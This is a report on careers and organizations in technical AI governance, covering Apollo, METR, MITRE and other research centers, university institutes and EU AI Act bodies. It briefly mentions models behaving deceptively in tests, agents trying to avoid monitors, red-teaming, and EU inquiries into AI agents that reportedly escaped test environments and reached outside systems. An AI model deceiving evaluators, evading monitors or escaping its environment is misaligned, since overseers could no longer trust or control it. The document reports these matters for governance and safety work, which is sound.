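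Apollo's governance team wrote the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a long report on internal deployment, with Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, and several of Apollo's technical researchers.

Technical colleagues can tell a policy researcher whether a safeguard would work. For example, a lawyer could draft a rule requiring companies to monitor the AI agents they use internally. Apollo's technical staff have watched models behave deceptively in tests, so they can judge whether a given monitor would catch an agent that was trying to avoid it. An analyst at a think tank without technical staff would have to rely on published results or the company's own description of the monitor.

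Apollo asks for at least six years of work experience and is open to people from academia, industry and private practice. It looks for research that has changed thinking in the applicant's field, and for good judgment about which questions matter. The whole team works from the belief that rules developed in the next two years will affect whether people stay in control of AI. Unlike MIRI, though, Apollo doesn't ask applicants to support a particular policy, so colleagues can disagree about a halt.

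METR's policy staff work beside its evaluators and have compared the safety policies of AI companies. These policies often name an ability that would require stronger safeguards, and METR's technical staff can say whether any test would reveal that a model had reached it. The technical staff also built RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. Because they ran the tests, they know something the scores alone don't show an outside analyst, namely which failures reflected a real limit and which came from a badly configured tool.

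Transluce, a nonprofit that builds software for examining AI models, makes Docent, a tool for searching and analyzing long records of what AI agents have done. If a government wanted companies to keep such records for auditors, Transluce's engineers could tell their governance colleagues what the records would need to contain and how much of the review could be automated. Without that advice, a regulator might receive a large volume of records that nobody could use.

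Policy staff at an organization that runs evaluations have some incentive to recommend rules that call for more evaluations. MIRI's technical governance team does not depend on evaluations for income, which may have made it easier for the team to write about what evaluations can't do.

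## Federally funded research centers and government contractors in AI assurance

US government agencies often rely on engineers at federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) or private contractors to find out whether an AI system they are buying works well enough for the job. This work is called AI assurance. The engineers often work directly for the agency making the decision, while researchers at GovAI or CSET may never learn whether an official used their findings.

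### The bargain behind an FFRDC

According to Gallo's 2026 Congressional Research Service report, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, 12 federal agencies sponsored 41 FFRDCs in February 2026. The model dates from the Second World War, when the government needed scientists and engineers quickly. Because contractors run the centers, many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to their staff.

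The sponsoring agency and the organization that runs the center sign an agreement setting out the center's mission. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) limits the agreement to five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center and whether someone else could do the work. Renewals can continue for decades; the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

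A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) can see sensitive government data, and suppliers' proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor can't. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and it can't compete with private companies for federal contracts.

Federally funded research centers can get access to companies' proprietary information because they are barred from competing with those companies. Suppose three companies offer the Air Force software that finds vehicles in satellite images. To compare the products fairly, engineers would want to know what data each company trained its software on and where the software had failed. The companies would be unlikely to share that information with a firm that might later bid against them.

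The ban has exceptions. The organization that runs an FFRDC can compete for contracts through its other divisions. A 1994 law also lets three defense research laboratories respond to government calls for research proposals: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing center run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Department of War (also called the Department of Defense) confirms this exception in its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*.

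### Laboratories, university centers and SETA contractors

Of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, 16 are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) run by private organizations. They differ from other FFRDCs in their equipment and their emphasis on experiments. Of the 41 FFRDCs, 26 are research and development laboratories, 10 are centers for studies and analysis, and five specialize in systems engineering, which is making the parts of a complex system work together. A laboratory might invent a new way to test an AI model, while a systems engineering center might check whether the model still works once it is connected to an aircraft's sensors.

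University-affiliated research centers (UARCs) also have long-term relationships with a sponsor. The Defense Department sponsors all 15, including the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. A UARC must belong to a university and include education in its mission. It is freer than an FFRDC to compete for other contracts.

Contractors that supply systems engineering and technical assistance (SETA) are usually companies. Their employees help a government program office write requirements, check suppliers' claims and plan tests, often working in the agency's offices. A SETA contract is generally shorter than an FFRDC's relationship with its sponsor, and a competitor can win the next one. Conflict-of-interest rules usually stop a company that helped write the requirements from selling the system.

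The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, argues that its industry can do systems engineering at least as well as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, partly agreed. It concluded that companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from FFRDCs, but that avoiding conflicts of interest and protecting confidential information were still good reasons to use a center.

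### The case for working inside government purchasing

The best argument for this arrangement is that it reaches the systems the government buys and uses. A principle such as "AI should be reliable" changes little until somebody turns it into a number that a supplier has to meet. Reuel and colleagues call this kind of work operationalization. An engineer at an FFRDC can help an agency put the number in a contract, test the product and explain the result before the agency pays. If the supplier later replaces the model inside the product, the same engineer may still be there to test it again.

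This influence doesn't require a new law or an international agreement. It also covers ordinary failures that think tanks interested in catastrophic risk tend to study less, such as a system that works in a demonstration but fails in bad weather.

Much assurance work is confidential, so outsiders have trouble checking how often it changes a decision. The government's own oversight also has gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Pentagon office responsible for FFRDC policy lacked yearly access to information on the centers' performance. In 2024 it found that the Department of Homeland Security was not fully analyzing feedback from officials who used its centers' work.

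### From a requirement to a decision

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several federally funded research and development centers, has published a general method for assuring AI systems. *A Repeatable Process for Assuring AI-enabled Systems* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) centers on an assurance plan, which an agency maintains for as long as it uses the system. According to the summary in Contentree's *AI Assurance*, the process has four steps: discovering what needs assurance, characterizing the risks, evaluating them and managing them.

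Suppose a government hospital network wants to buy software that reads chest scans and moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. An assurance investigator first works out what could go wrong. MITRE's *Risk Discovery Protocol* provides a checklist for this step. MITRE built it by combining more than 50 existing frameworks into 66 assurance needs in 11 categories, according to MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*. For the hospital network, the needs might include protecting patients' privacy and working equally well on scans from older machines. The most important is probably that the software rarely misses an urgent case.

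The hospital network and the investigator turn this need into a requirement that the software miss fewer than 1 in 100 urgent scans. The test plan then needs a sample size. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* urgent scans would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 299 scans. So 299 urgent scans without a miss would show with 95 percent confidence that the software meets the requirement. If only one scan in 20 is urgent, the team would need about 6,000 scans to find that many urgent ones.

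Extending the test to 473 scans after one miss would raise the risk of approving software with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent to about 7.6 percent, above the 5 percent the team had accepted. Such software has about a 5.0 percent chance of passing at 299 scans and a further 2.6 percent chance of passing after the extension. Testing 473 scans would have been enough if the plan had allowed one miss from the start. The plan therefore has to set the stopping rule before anyone sees the results.

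The team also needs to test how radiologists work with the software, because they might become slower to open scans it ranks as routine, which would make each miss more dangerous. The team could measure how quickly radiologists diagnose urgent cases with and without the software. MITRE's *AI Assurance and Discovery Lab Overview* (2024) describes a web-based test harness that MITRE built for experiments in which people work with an AI system. The team could also do red-teaming, which means deliberately creating bad conditions or attacking the system to see how it fails, for example by giving the software blurred images or files with the wrong patient details.

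An assurance report has to let someone who was not at the review judge the evidence. DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a template from a data science program with a social mission, has spaces for the date of the review, the people interviewed and the documents examined. The reviewers then give separate opinions on whether the organization built and monitors the system properly and whether the results match the system's goals. Both opinions are needed because a hospital could follow every recommended procedure and still have software that misses too many urgent cases.

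The hospital network decides whether to reject the software, restrict it to newer scanners, or accept it despite the miss because patients currently wait even longer. The engineers can estimate the risks of each choice, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk patients should bear.

MITRE has piloted its process at its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia. The lab works on systems at every stage, from an idea to a product already in use, according to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*. Because MITRE developed the process, its own tests are weaker evidence than tests by outsiders. The most useful evidence would show whether systems that went through the process failed less often afterward.

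Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have also noticed a shortage of practical methods. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few existing resources covered both how people build an AI system and what results it produces.

### The main employers

The centers that do assurance work vary widely in size and purpose. The figures below come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026) and cover all research and development, not just AI.

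| Center | Operator | Sponsor | Spending, fiscal 2025 (millions) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Defense | $1,504 | +4.3% |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | MITRE | Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Social Security | $203 | −28.0% |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | MITRE | Transportation | $201 | +7.7% |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | MITRE | Health and Human Services | $188 | −24.3% |
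| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | MITRE | Homeland Security | $162 | −36.4% |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon | Defense | $157 | +6.5% |
| Systems and Analyses Center | Institute for Defense Analyses | Defense | $248 | +5.6% |
| Science and Technology Policy Institute | Institute for Defense Analyses | National Science Foundation | $8 | −30.1% |
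| Aerospace FFRDC | Aerospace Corporation | Defense | $1,386 | +5.2% |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Defense | $1,504 | +9.2% |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | UT-Battelle | Energy | $2,287 | +8.2% |

MITRE also runs a small cybersecurity center for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. MITRE has sponsors in defense, health, aviation and tax collection, so it is a good choice for someone who wants to apply the same assurance methods to different systems. Four of the five people who wrote its repeatable process have PhDs. That group is too small to show whom MITRE usually hires, but it suggests that a doctorate helps with designing methods. Building a test harness or attacking a model depends more on software and security skills.

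The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) suits people interested in security and incidents. Its CERT team has helped organizations respond to computer security problems since 1988, and in 2023 the SEI set up a similar team for AI. About 90 percent of its research funding comes from the Defense Department.

Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) mostly evaluate evidence and advise officials. They have long supported the Pentagon's office of operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. AI makes this testing harder because a system that learned from data can fail in situations its designers never thought to test. Statisticians and operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve decisions, have directly relevant skills.

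The Aerospace Corporation works mainly on military space systems. Satellites are hard to repair in orbit, so engineers need strong evidence about the software before launch. The company also works outside the space sector. GovConWire reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration awarded it a $250 million systems engineering contract in June 2025.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened a center for AI security research in 2023. National laboratories are well suited to researchers who want to develop new tests, especially tests that need large computers or specialized facilities.

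Many relevant jobs are listed under test and evaluation, systems engineering, operations research or machine learning security rather than "AI assurance." Much of the defense centers' work is classified, so their jobs often require US citizenship and the ability to get a security clearance, whereas RAND's AI center usually prefers a clearance but does not require one. Projects on health care or aviation are more likely to be open to people who can't get a clearance, though conditions vary by job.

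### Shared methods and an unasked question

Civilian technical governance researchers would recognize most of these methods. METR, which evaluates models, and Apollo Research, which looks for ways models deceive people, would both understand a MITRE red-teaming exercise. Incident data would be familiar to them too. MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. It planned to add anonymized incidents from ATLAS contributors to the information its assurance teams use, according to MITRE's *A Repeatable Process for Assuring AI-enabled Systems* (2024), a second document with the same title.

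RAND and METR test what a model could do for any user, including a criminal, while an assurance team tests whether a particular system is good enough for a particular agency and task. The same language model could be acceptable for summarizing maintenance records but far too unreliable for choosing targets.

Assurance engineers rarely have to ask whether a system should be built. MITRE's *AI Assurance* defines the work as finding, assessing and managing risks throughout a system's life, which assumes the system will exist. The Pentagon's procedure for deciding whether to build is in Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit*, a guide to responsible AI. Project staff identify the relevant laws and the people affected, define the use, and then decide whether to proceed. That decision covers only a single project and does not address MIRI's question of whether anyone should develop more powerful AI.

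Assurance engineers can reasonably leave it to others to decide whether a system should be used at all. Elected officials and their appointees should decide whether the military uses AI to select targets, and an engineer who refused to test such a system on principle might leave the job to someone less careful. But the engineers may be the first to see that no safeguard is good enough, and a center that depends on its sponsor for nearly all its money may find it awkward to say so. Agencies can reduce this problem by asking assurance teams, before the design is settled, what evidence would justify canceling the project.

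### Cuts and growth in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 MITRE told Virginia's government that it would lay off 442 people in McLean by June 3. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025) reports that the Trump administration had announced the cancellation of more than $28 million in MITRE contracts. In Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025), MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, explained that not all the layoffs came directly from canceled contracts. MITRE also expected to lose other work as the government's priorities changed. Peters said that MITRE should not look like "consultants or a kind of job shop". Critics of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) use similar terms to describe the work that companies could do instead.

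MITRE's centers for homeland security, health care, and tax and benefits agencies spent a combined $553 million in fiscal 2025, about 30 percent less than the year before. Spending at its defense and aviation centers grew, so the total for all MITRE centers fell by only about 6 percent. Because the fiscal year began in October 2024, these figures do not cover a full year of the new administration's decisions.

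The shift probably made AI assurance less accessible to people without US citizenship, since the civilian centers that shrank were the most likely to have work open to them. It also made MITRE more dependent on defense. In summer 2025 the Air Force extended MITRE's contract to run the National Security Engineering Center until September 30, 2026, without competition and for up to $583.9 million, according to EnvZone's *$583.9M Air Force Contract to MITRE for Federally Funded R&D Center Operations* (2025).

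In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half. Spending at IDA's main defense center still rose that year, but a smaller testing office has fewer people to commission studies and act on the results.

Defense FFRDCs also can't grow freely when demand for AI testing rises. Congress limits how many staff-years the Pentagon can buy from them each year, and every defense spending law since 1993 has barred the department from creating new ones. In 2018 officials told the Government Accountability Office that demand was much greater than the limit allowed and that they were postponing work. SETA companies and university-affiliated centers can take on some of that work, so an applicant who finds few openings at an FFRDC may find a similar job at one of them.

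## University research centers

University researchers can usually publish what they find, while engineers who test AI for a government sponsor often can't. Other specialists review the university papers before a journal or conference accepts them. A university researcher who concluded that no safeguard was good enough for a particular use of AI could publish that conclusion without asking the agency that wanted the system.

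Universities also give researchers time to work on questions before any client or government needs the answers. In autumn 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was hiring two researchers to find ways of checking what an AI data center is computing, for use in future international agreements, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies*. No such agreement exists, so other experts have time to try to defeat the methods before anyone relies on them.

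Both advantages have drawbacks. Peer review can take more than a year, and many of the researchers have jobs that last only as long as a grant.

### MIT's AI Risk Initiative

The MIT AI Risk Initiative collects what others have written about AI risks and builds free databases from it. The initiative is part of MIT FutureTech, a group of economists, computer scientists and engineers who study progress in computing, and works closely with the University of Queensland in Australia.

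People who write about AI risk often use the same word for different problems. To reduce the confusion, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. It classifies each risk by cause (a person or an AI system, deliberately or not, before or after deployment) and by effect, from discrimination to weapons development. A company drawing up its own list of risks can start with the repository instead of reading 74 documents. The total reflects how much people have written and is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is, since most of the entries fall into 24 groups.

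The incident tracker covers harm that has already happened. It uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Journalists cover only some incidents, and only some of those reach the database, as TIME has reported. A rising count could mean more harm or just more news coverage.

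The initiative's mitigations database holds 831 measures for reducing risk. According to *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), 98 percent of them fit into the researchers' four categories and 23 subcategories. The figure is less impressive because the researchers revised the categories while sorting to accommodate measures that didn't fit. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticizes the scheme for relying on published literature and adds categories drawn from what organizations did after real incidents.

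The governance map, built with CSET, classifies more than 1,000 documents from CSET's AGORA collection by the risks and industries they address. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a method the researchers then applied to more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (2026) treats the resulting patterns as provisional and acknowledges that most of the documents are American.

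### What 272 experts expect

None of these databases shows which risks matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put that question to 272 experts in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may change their answers in the next round. The experts estimated how likely each of the 24 kinds of risk was to cause different levels of harm by late 2030, rating only the risks they knew well.

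The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and organizations carried on as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to 12 percent if governments and organizations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

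The 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe includes events that kill nobody, such as a software failure that costs $150 billion, so it is not the chance of a million deaths. A loss of $50 billion has no level on the scale, because the level below catastrophic stops at $10 billion. The five most severe risks differed by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little.

Outsiders can check much of this because Saeri and colleagues published their data. They disclosed that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but say it did not influence the results.

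Research like this requires skill in surveys and statistics, and the initiative hires for it. Its senior researcher post requires at least five years of applied research, publications in an applied social science or a relevant field, and experience with surveys and systematic reviews, according to MIT FutureTech's *Senior Researcher*. A PhD and expertise in AI risk or governance are preferred but not required. Applicants complete a short test task and an interview, and may do a paid work trial.

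Alexander Saeri, the project director at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, has a doctorate in social psychology, and his colleague Peter Slattery has one in information systems. Simon Mylius, who developed the incident tracker, led systems engineering teams for more than a decade before taking a GovAI fellowship, according to the initiative's *About Us* page.

In January 2026 the initiative was also looking for a part-time engineer to build software that finds documents, extracts claims about AI risks and classifies them, according to MIT FutureTech's *ML Engineer* (2026). Part of the job was to work out which of a language model's judgments a person still had to check.

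### Verification research at Oxford

Inspectors enforcing a treaty like the one MIRI's researchers drafted would have to tell whether a data center was training AI models or running them for ordinary use, even if its owner refused to reveal the models or its customers' data. Oxford's verification project is looking for methods that keep this information private and resist cheating. These aims conflict because an inspector who sees less is easier to deceive.

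For its junior post, Oxford asks for doctoral-level or equivalent expertise in a technical area of AI, and ideally some experience in a field such as arms control. The senior researcher pursues an independent agenda and builds relationships with governments and industry. Unlike MIRI, Oxford doesn't ask applicants to work toward an Off Switch.

Oxford's engineering department has a separate Technical AI Governance program, which works with the initiative. In September 2026 it advertised for a researcher to study AI systems that keep learning while people use them, according to the University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026). The researcher would look inside these systems to see whether their safety properties persist as the systems learn.

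This work is close to ordinary safety research, which Reuel and colleagues leave out of their definition unless it also supports governance. It could well support governance, since a regulator who approved a system in March would want to know whether the test results still applied in June. Oxford required a PhD and a strong publication record for the post. The program also funds doctoral students, according to TSG Lab, an Oxford research group.

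### Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, runs an AI Security Initiative that writes risk-management guidance and takes part in standards bodies. In February 2026, six of its researchers published a 67-page guide to managing the risks of AI agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). They argued that methods designed for AI models are inadequate for systems that make decisions and pursue sub-goals on their own. Such a guide reports no experiment, so the best test would be whether companies that follow it have fewer incidents.

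Four of the six also co-wrote the MIT survey, and many of its authors served on its expert panel. The field is small enough that a paper's reviewers may well have worked with its authors.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) covers digital platforms, privacy and security, and the effects of AI on society. Its call for 2026–27 fellows listed what each professor wanted to study. Three of them wanted someone to work on evaluating AI models with limited access to data, and to connect this work to European and New York City law (CITP, 2025). Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI as a "normal technology", was especially open to social scientists.

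Of the five postdoctoral researchers CITP announced for that year, one is a computer scientist. The other four have doctorates from programs in sociology, politics, information studies, and psychology with social policy.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has advertised for a postdoctoral researcher on the governance of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. Computer scientist Percy Liang and law professor Daniel Ho would jointly supervise the researcher, according to Stanford HAI's *Postdoctoral Researcher Position*. Working with both, the researcher could find out early whether an idea was technically sound and whether an agency had the legal power to use it.

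### Who chooses the question

A university's freedom belongs mainly to its professors. Other researchers have different amounts of it, depending on the job.

| Role | Who usually chooses the question | Who usually raises the money | What helps most with the next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | The professor, within what funders will support | The professor | Influential papers, grants, successful students |
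| Postdoctoral researcher | The adviser sets the topic and the researcher shapes the project | The adviser or the center | Papers, preferably as lead author |
| Doctoral student | The student and supervisor together | The supervisor, or a scholarship | A thesis and several papers |
| Research staff | The project's director | The director, often with help from staff | Finished projects and management experience |

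Some jobs don't fit the table. The 2026 director of Berkeley's AI Security Initiative is a staff member with a professor's duties, who spends a quarter of the time on original research and a fifth on fundraising, according to UC Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Senior Researcher* describes a job that includes helping to write grant proposals. The researcher is first assigned to review how major organizations respond to AI risks, but may start other projects later.

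A postdoctoral researcher who spends a year correcting and updating a database helps everyone who uses it, but a committee hiring a professor will probably look for new papers. Centers that maintain databases therefore have good reason to employ research staff, whose careers depend less on publishing something new.

### Jobs that end with the grant

A grant usually pays a university's staff to work on a defined project for a fixed period. When the money runs out, their jobs end unless the director has found more. MIT's senior researcher post is for one year, and renewal depends on funding and the needs of the project. Princeton's postdoctoral posts typically last 12 months, with a second year dependent on funding and performance. Oxford's two verification posts last two years.

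Short contracts limit the research people can do. Someone on a one-year term may have to start looking for another job after six or eight months, and would be unwise to begin a two-year project. Time for long projects is one of the best arguments for universities, but the people who have it are mostly professors with permanent posts, who also have to teach and raise money. Oxford offered the senior researcher in its Technical AI Governance program a one-year contract, with a possible second year. The program's administrator got a three-year contract, according to the University of Oxford's *Programme Officer* (2026).

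Successive grants can still support long-running research. In late 2024 Oxford advertised a post on a two-year project about using computing hardware to monitor AI without exposing private information, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Postdoctoral Researcher*. The posts it advertised in 2026 cover much the same subject. Someone hired for the first project might move to the second, but only if the new funding arrives before the old contract ends. Applicants can ask when the grant expires and whether anyone has applied for the next one.

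### Are universities too slow?

Slattery and colleagues released the first version of their repository paper on August 14, 2024. The journal version is dated March 30, 2026, more than 19 months later. The Commerce Department replaced its 2022 chip threshold after 12 months, so a study of that threshold that took 19 months to publish would have appeared about seven months after the replacement.

Officials could use version 4 of the repository almost four months before the journal paper came out. The researchers had released it by December 2025, adding nine frameworks and about 200 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). They had planned quarterly updates for that year, according to the initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). Berkeley's researchers also release their guides directly to readers, and they updated an earlier one, on general-purpose AI, after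 a year.

When a database is updated often, much of its material has never been peer reviewed. Keeping it current also takes constant work, and the initiative's *About Us* page still gives an older count of more than 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks.

This matters little for a list of laws or risks, because a reader who doubts an entry can open the original document. But an estimate such as the 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe depends on how the researchers worded the question and chose the experts, which few officials can judge. A reviewer might have noticed the missing range between $10 billion and $100 billion, but journals usually receive a study after the data are collected, when it is too late to ask 272 people again. Independent experts would be most useful for surveys like this one if they reviewed the questions before anyone answered them.

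## European nonprofits and research groups

The EU AI Act gives European nonprofits technical work on rules that have already been adopted. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with investigations and fines.

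Groups such as SaferAI in Paris and Pour Demain Europe in Brussels work on the premise that a law already in force needs people who can define compliance in measurable terms. If a company promises to add safeguards once a model could "significantly" help someone make a chemical weapon, an official checking that promise needs a test, a score that counts as significant, and a way to find out whether the safeguards work. A lawyer can't supply these alone, and if nobody outside the industry does, the official will have to use the company's own methods.

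### Duties, a code and unfinished standards

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs.

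The Act describes these duties briefly, and a code of practice fills in the detail. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, and the Commission confirmed it was adequate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

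CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, are writing technical standards for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk", such as those that screen job applicants. The standards are meant to be more exact than the Act. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The wording of a standard can therefore matter nearly as much as the wording of the Act.

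The Commission asked for these standards in 2021, and the drafting has fallen behind schedule, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. The drafting committee's newer calendar strictly limits the time for dealing with comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management on July 12, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The risk management standard is taking longer. Work on it began in April 2024, and a draft was ready for public comment in May 2026, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. DIN took comments in Germany until November 11. CEN and CENELEC still have to deal with the comments and hold a formal vote.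 They have more time than they expected because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level. Two companies could follow it while accepting very different levels of risk, so somebody will still have to judge whether each company's criteria are reasonable.

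There is not even a draft standard for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission wanted to try out the code of practice before commissioning standards for these models, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The delay also gives research groups several years to argue about what the code requires.

### The AI Office and the help it buys

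The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Joana Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's head of policy, argued that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

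The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers about a general-purpose model are insufficient, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

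In October the Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their AI agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and the agents were still being tested. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. To establish this, an investigator would have to use technical logs to reconstruct which outside systems an agent had reached.

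The office also pays outside organizations for expertise. It chose FAR.AI, an American safety research nonprofit, to lead a three-year project on how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team will develop threat models and risk thresholds, build evaluation tools and test advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI contributes red-teaming, and SecureBio, another American nonprofit, assesses biological threats. SaferAI is a partner working on governance and risk modeling, and GovAI is a subcontractor for threat modeling. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) describes a related contract on risks from how people and institutions use AI.

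These researchers will have direct access to the regulator. They may also test models against thresholds they helped set, so the AI Office would be wise to have other experts check those thresholds.

### SaferAI

SaferAI has the most technical agenda of the groups described here. It models the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control of AI, rates AI companies' risk management, and advises some of the leading companies. It also writes standards and works with policymakers, according to *Inside SaferAI*, an event notice from the training organization BlueDot Impact. Henry Papadatos is its executive director.

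Standards work takes patience and experience that AI researchers often lack. James Gealy, who leads it at SaferAI, co-leads the European risk management standard and edits an international technical specification on benchmarking and red-teaming advanced language models, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He spent 15 years in the space industry, where he trained satellite operators and worked on testing and launching spacecraft that resupplied the International Space Station, according to an OECD profile, *James Gealy*. An engineer with that background will have seen written requirements turned into tests before launch, which is similar to what AI companies would do to follow the standard.

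Chloé Touzet has a doctorate in social policy from Oxford and worked on employment and social affairs at the OECD, according to her OECD profile. Neither she nor Gealy came to SaferAI from machine learning.

In 2026 SaferAI was looking for a standards researcher, a governance researcher, a research engineer and a policy associate. Candidates for an opening in weapons risk modeling had a screening call, then a paid work test and an interview about their approach to the test. The last stage was a paid three-day trial with the team, according to SaferAI's *Research Scientist*. Someone with a full-time job would probably have to take leave for the trial, but both sides should learn more from three days of joint work than from a second interview.

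French matters more for dealing with the French government than for work on international standards. SaferAI once advertised for a French-speaking head of policy to deal with the government in Paris (SaferAI, *Head of Policy*). Many countries negotiate the standards that Gealy works on, and the draft on risk management exists in English.

### From a risk method to a company's score

SaferAI's ratings of AI companies grew out of a proposal for how these companies should manage risk. Siméon Campos and colleagues published the proposal in 2025, borrowing from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking.

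Under their proposal, a company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a risk indicator, such as how much a model improves a novice's chance of making a weapon, and a control indicator, such as the share of dangerous requests its safeguards block. When the risk indicator passes a set threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold. If it can't, the company pauses.

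An invented case shows how the two indicators connect. Suppose ten people a year would seriously attempt an attack, and a model without safeguards would raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The model would add 0.01 expected attacks a year. A company willing to accept no more than 0.001 would need safeguards that keep 90 percent of these people from getting the model's help. The result is only as accurate as the estimate of ten attackers, which nobody can measure well, but an outsider can at least see the estimate and dispute it.

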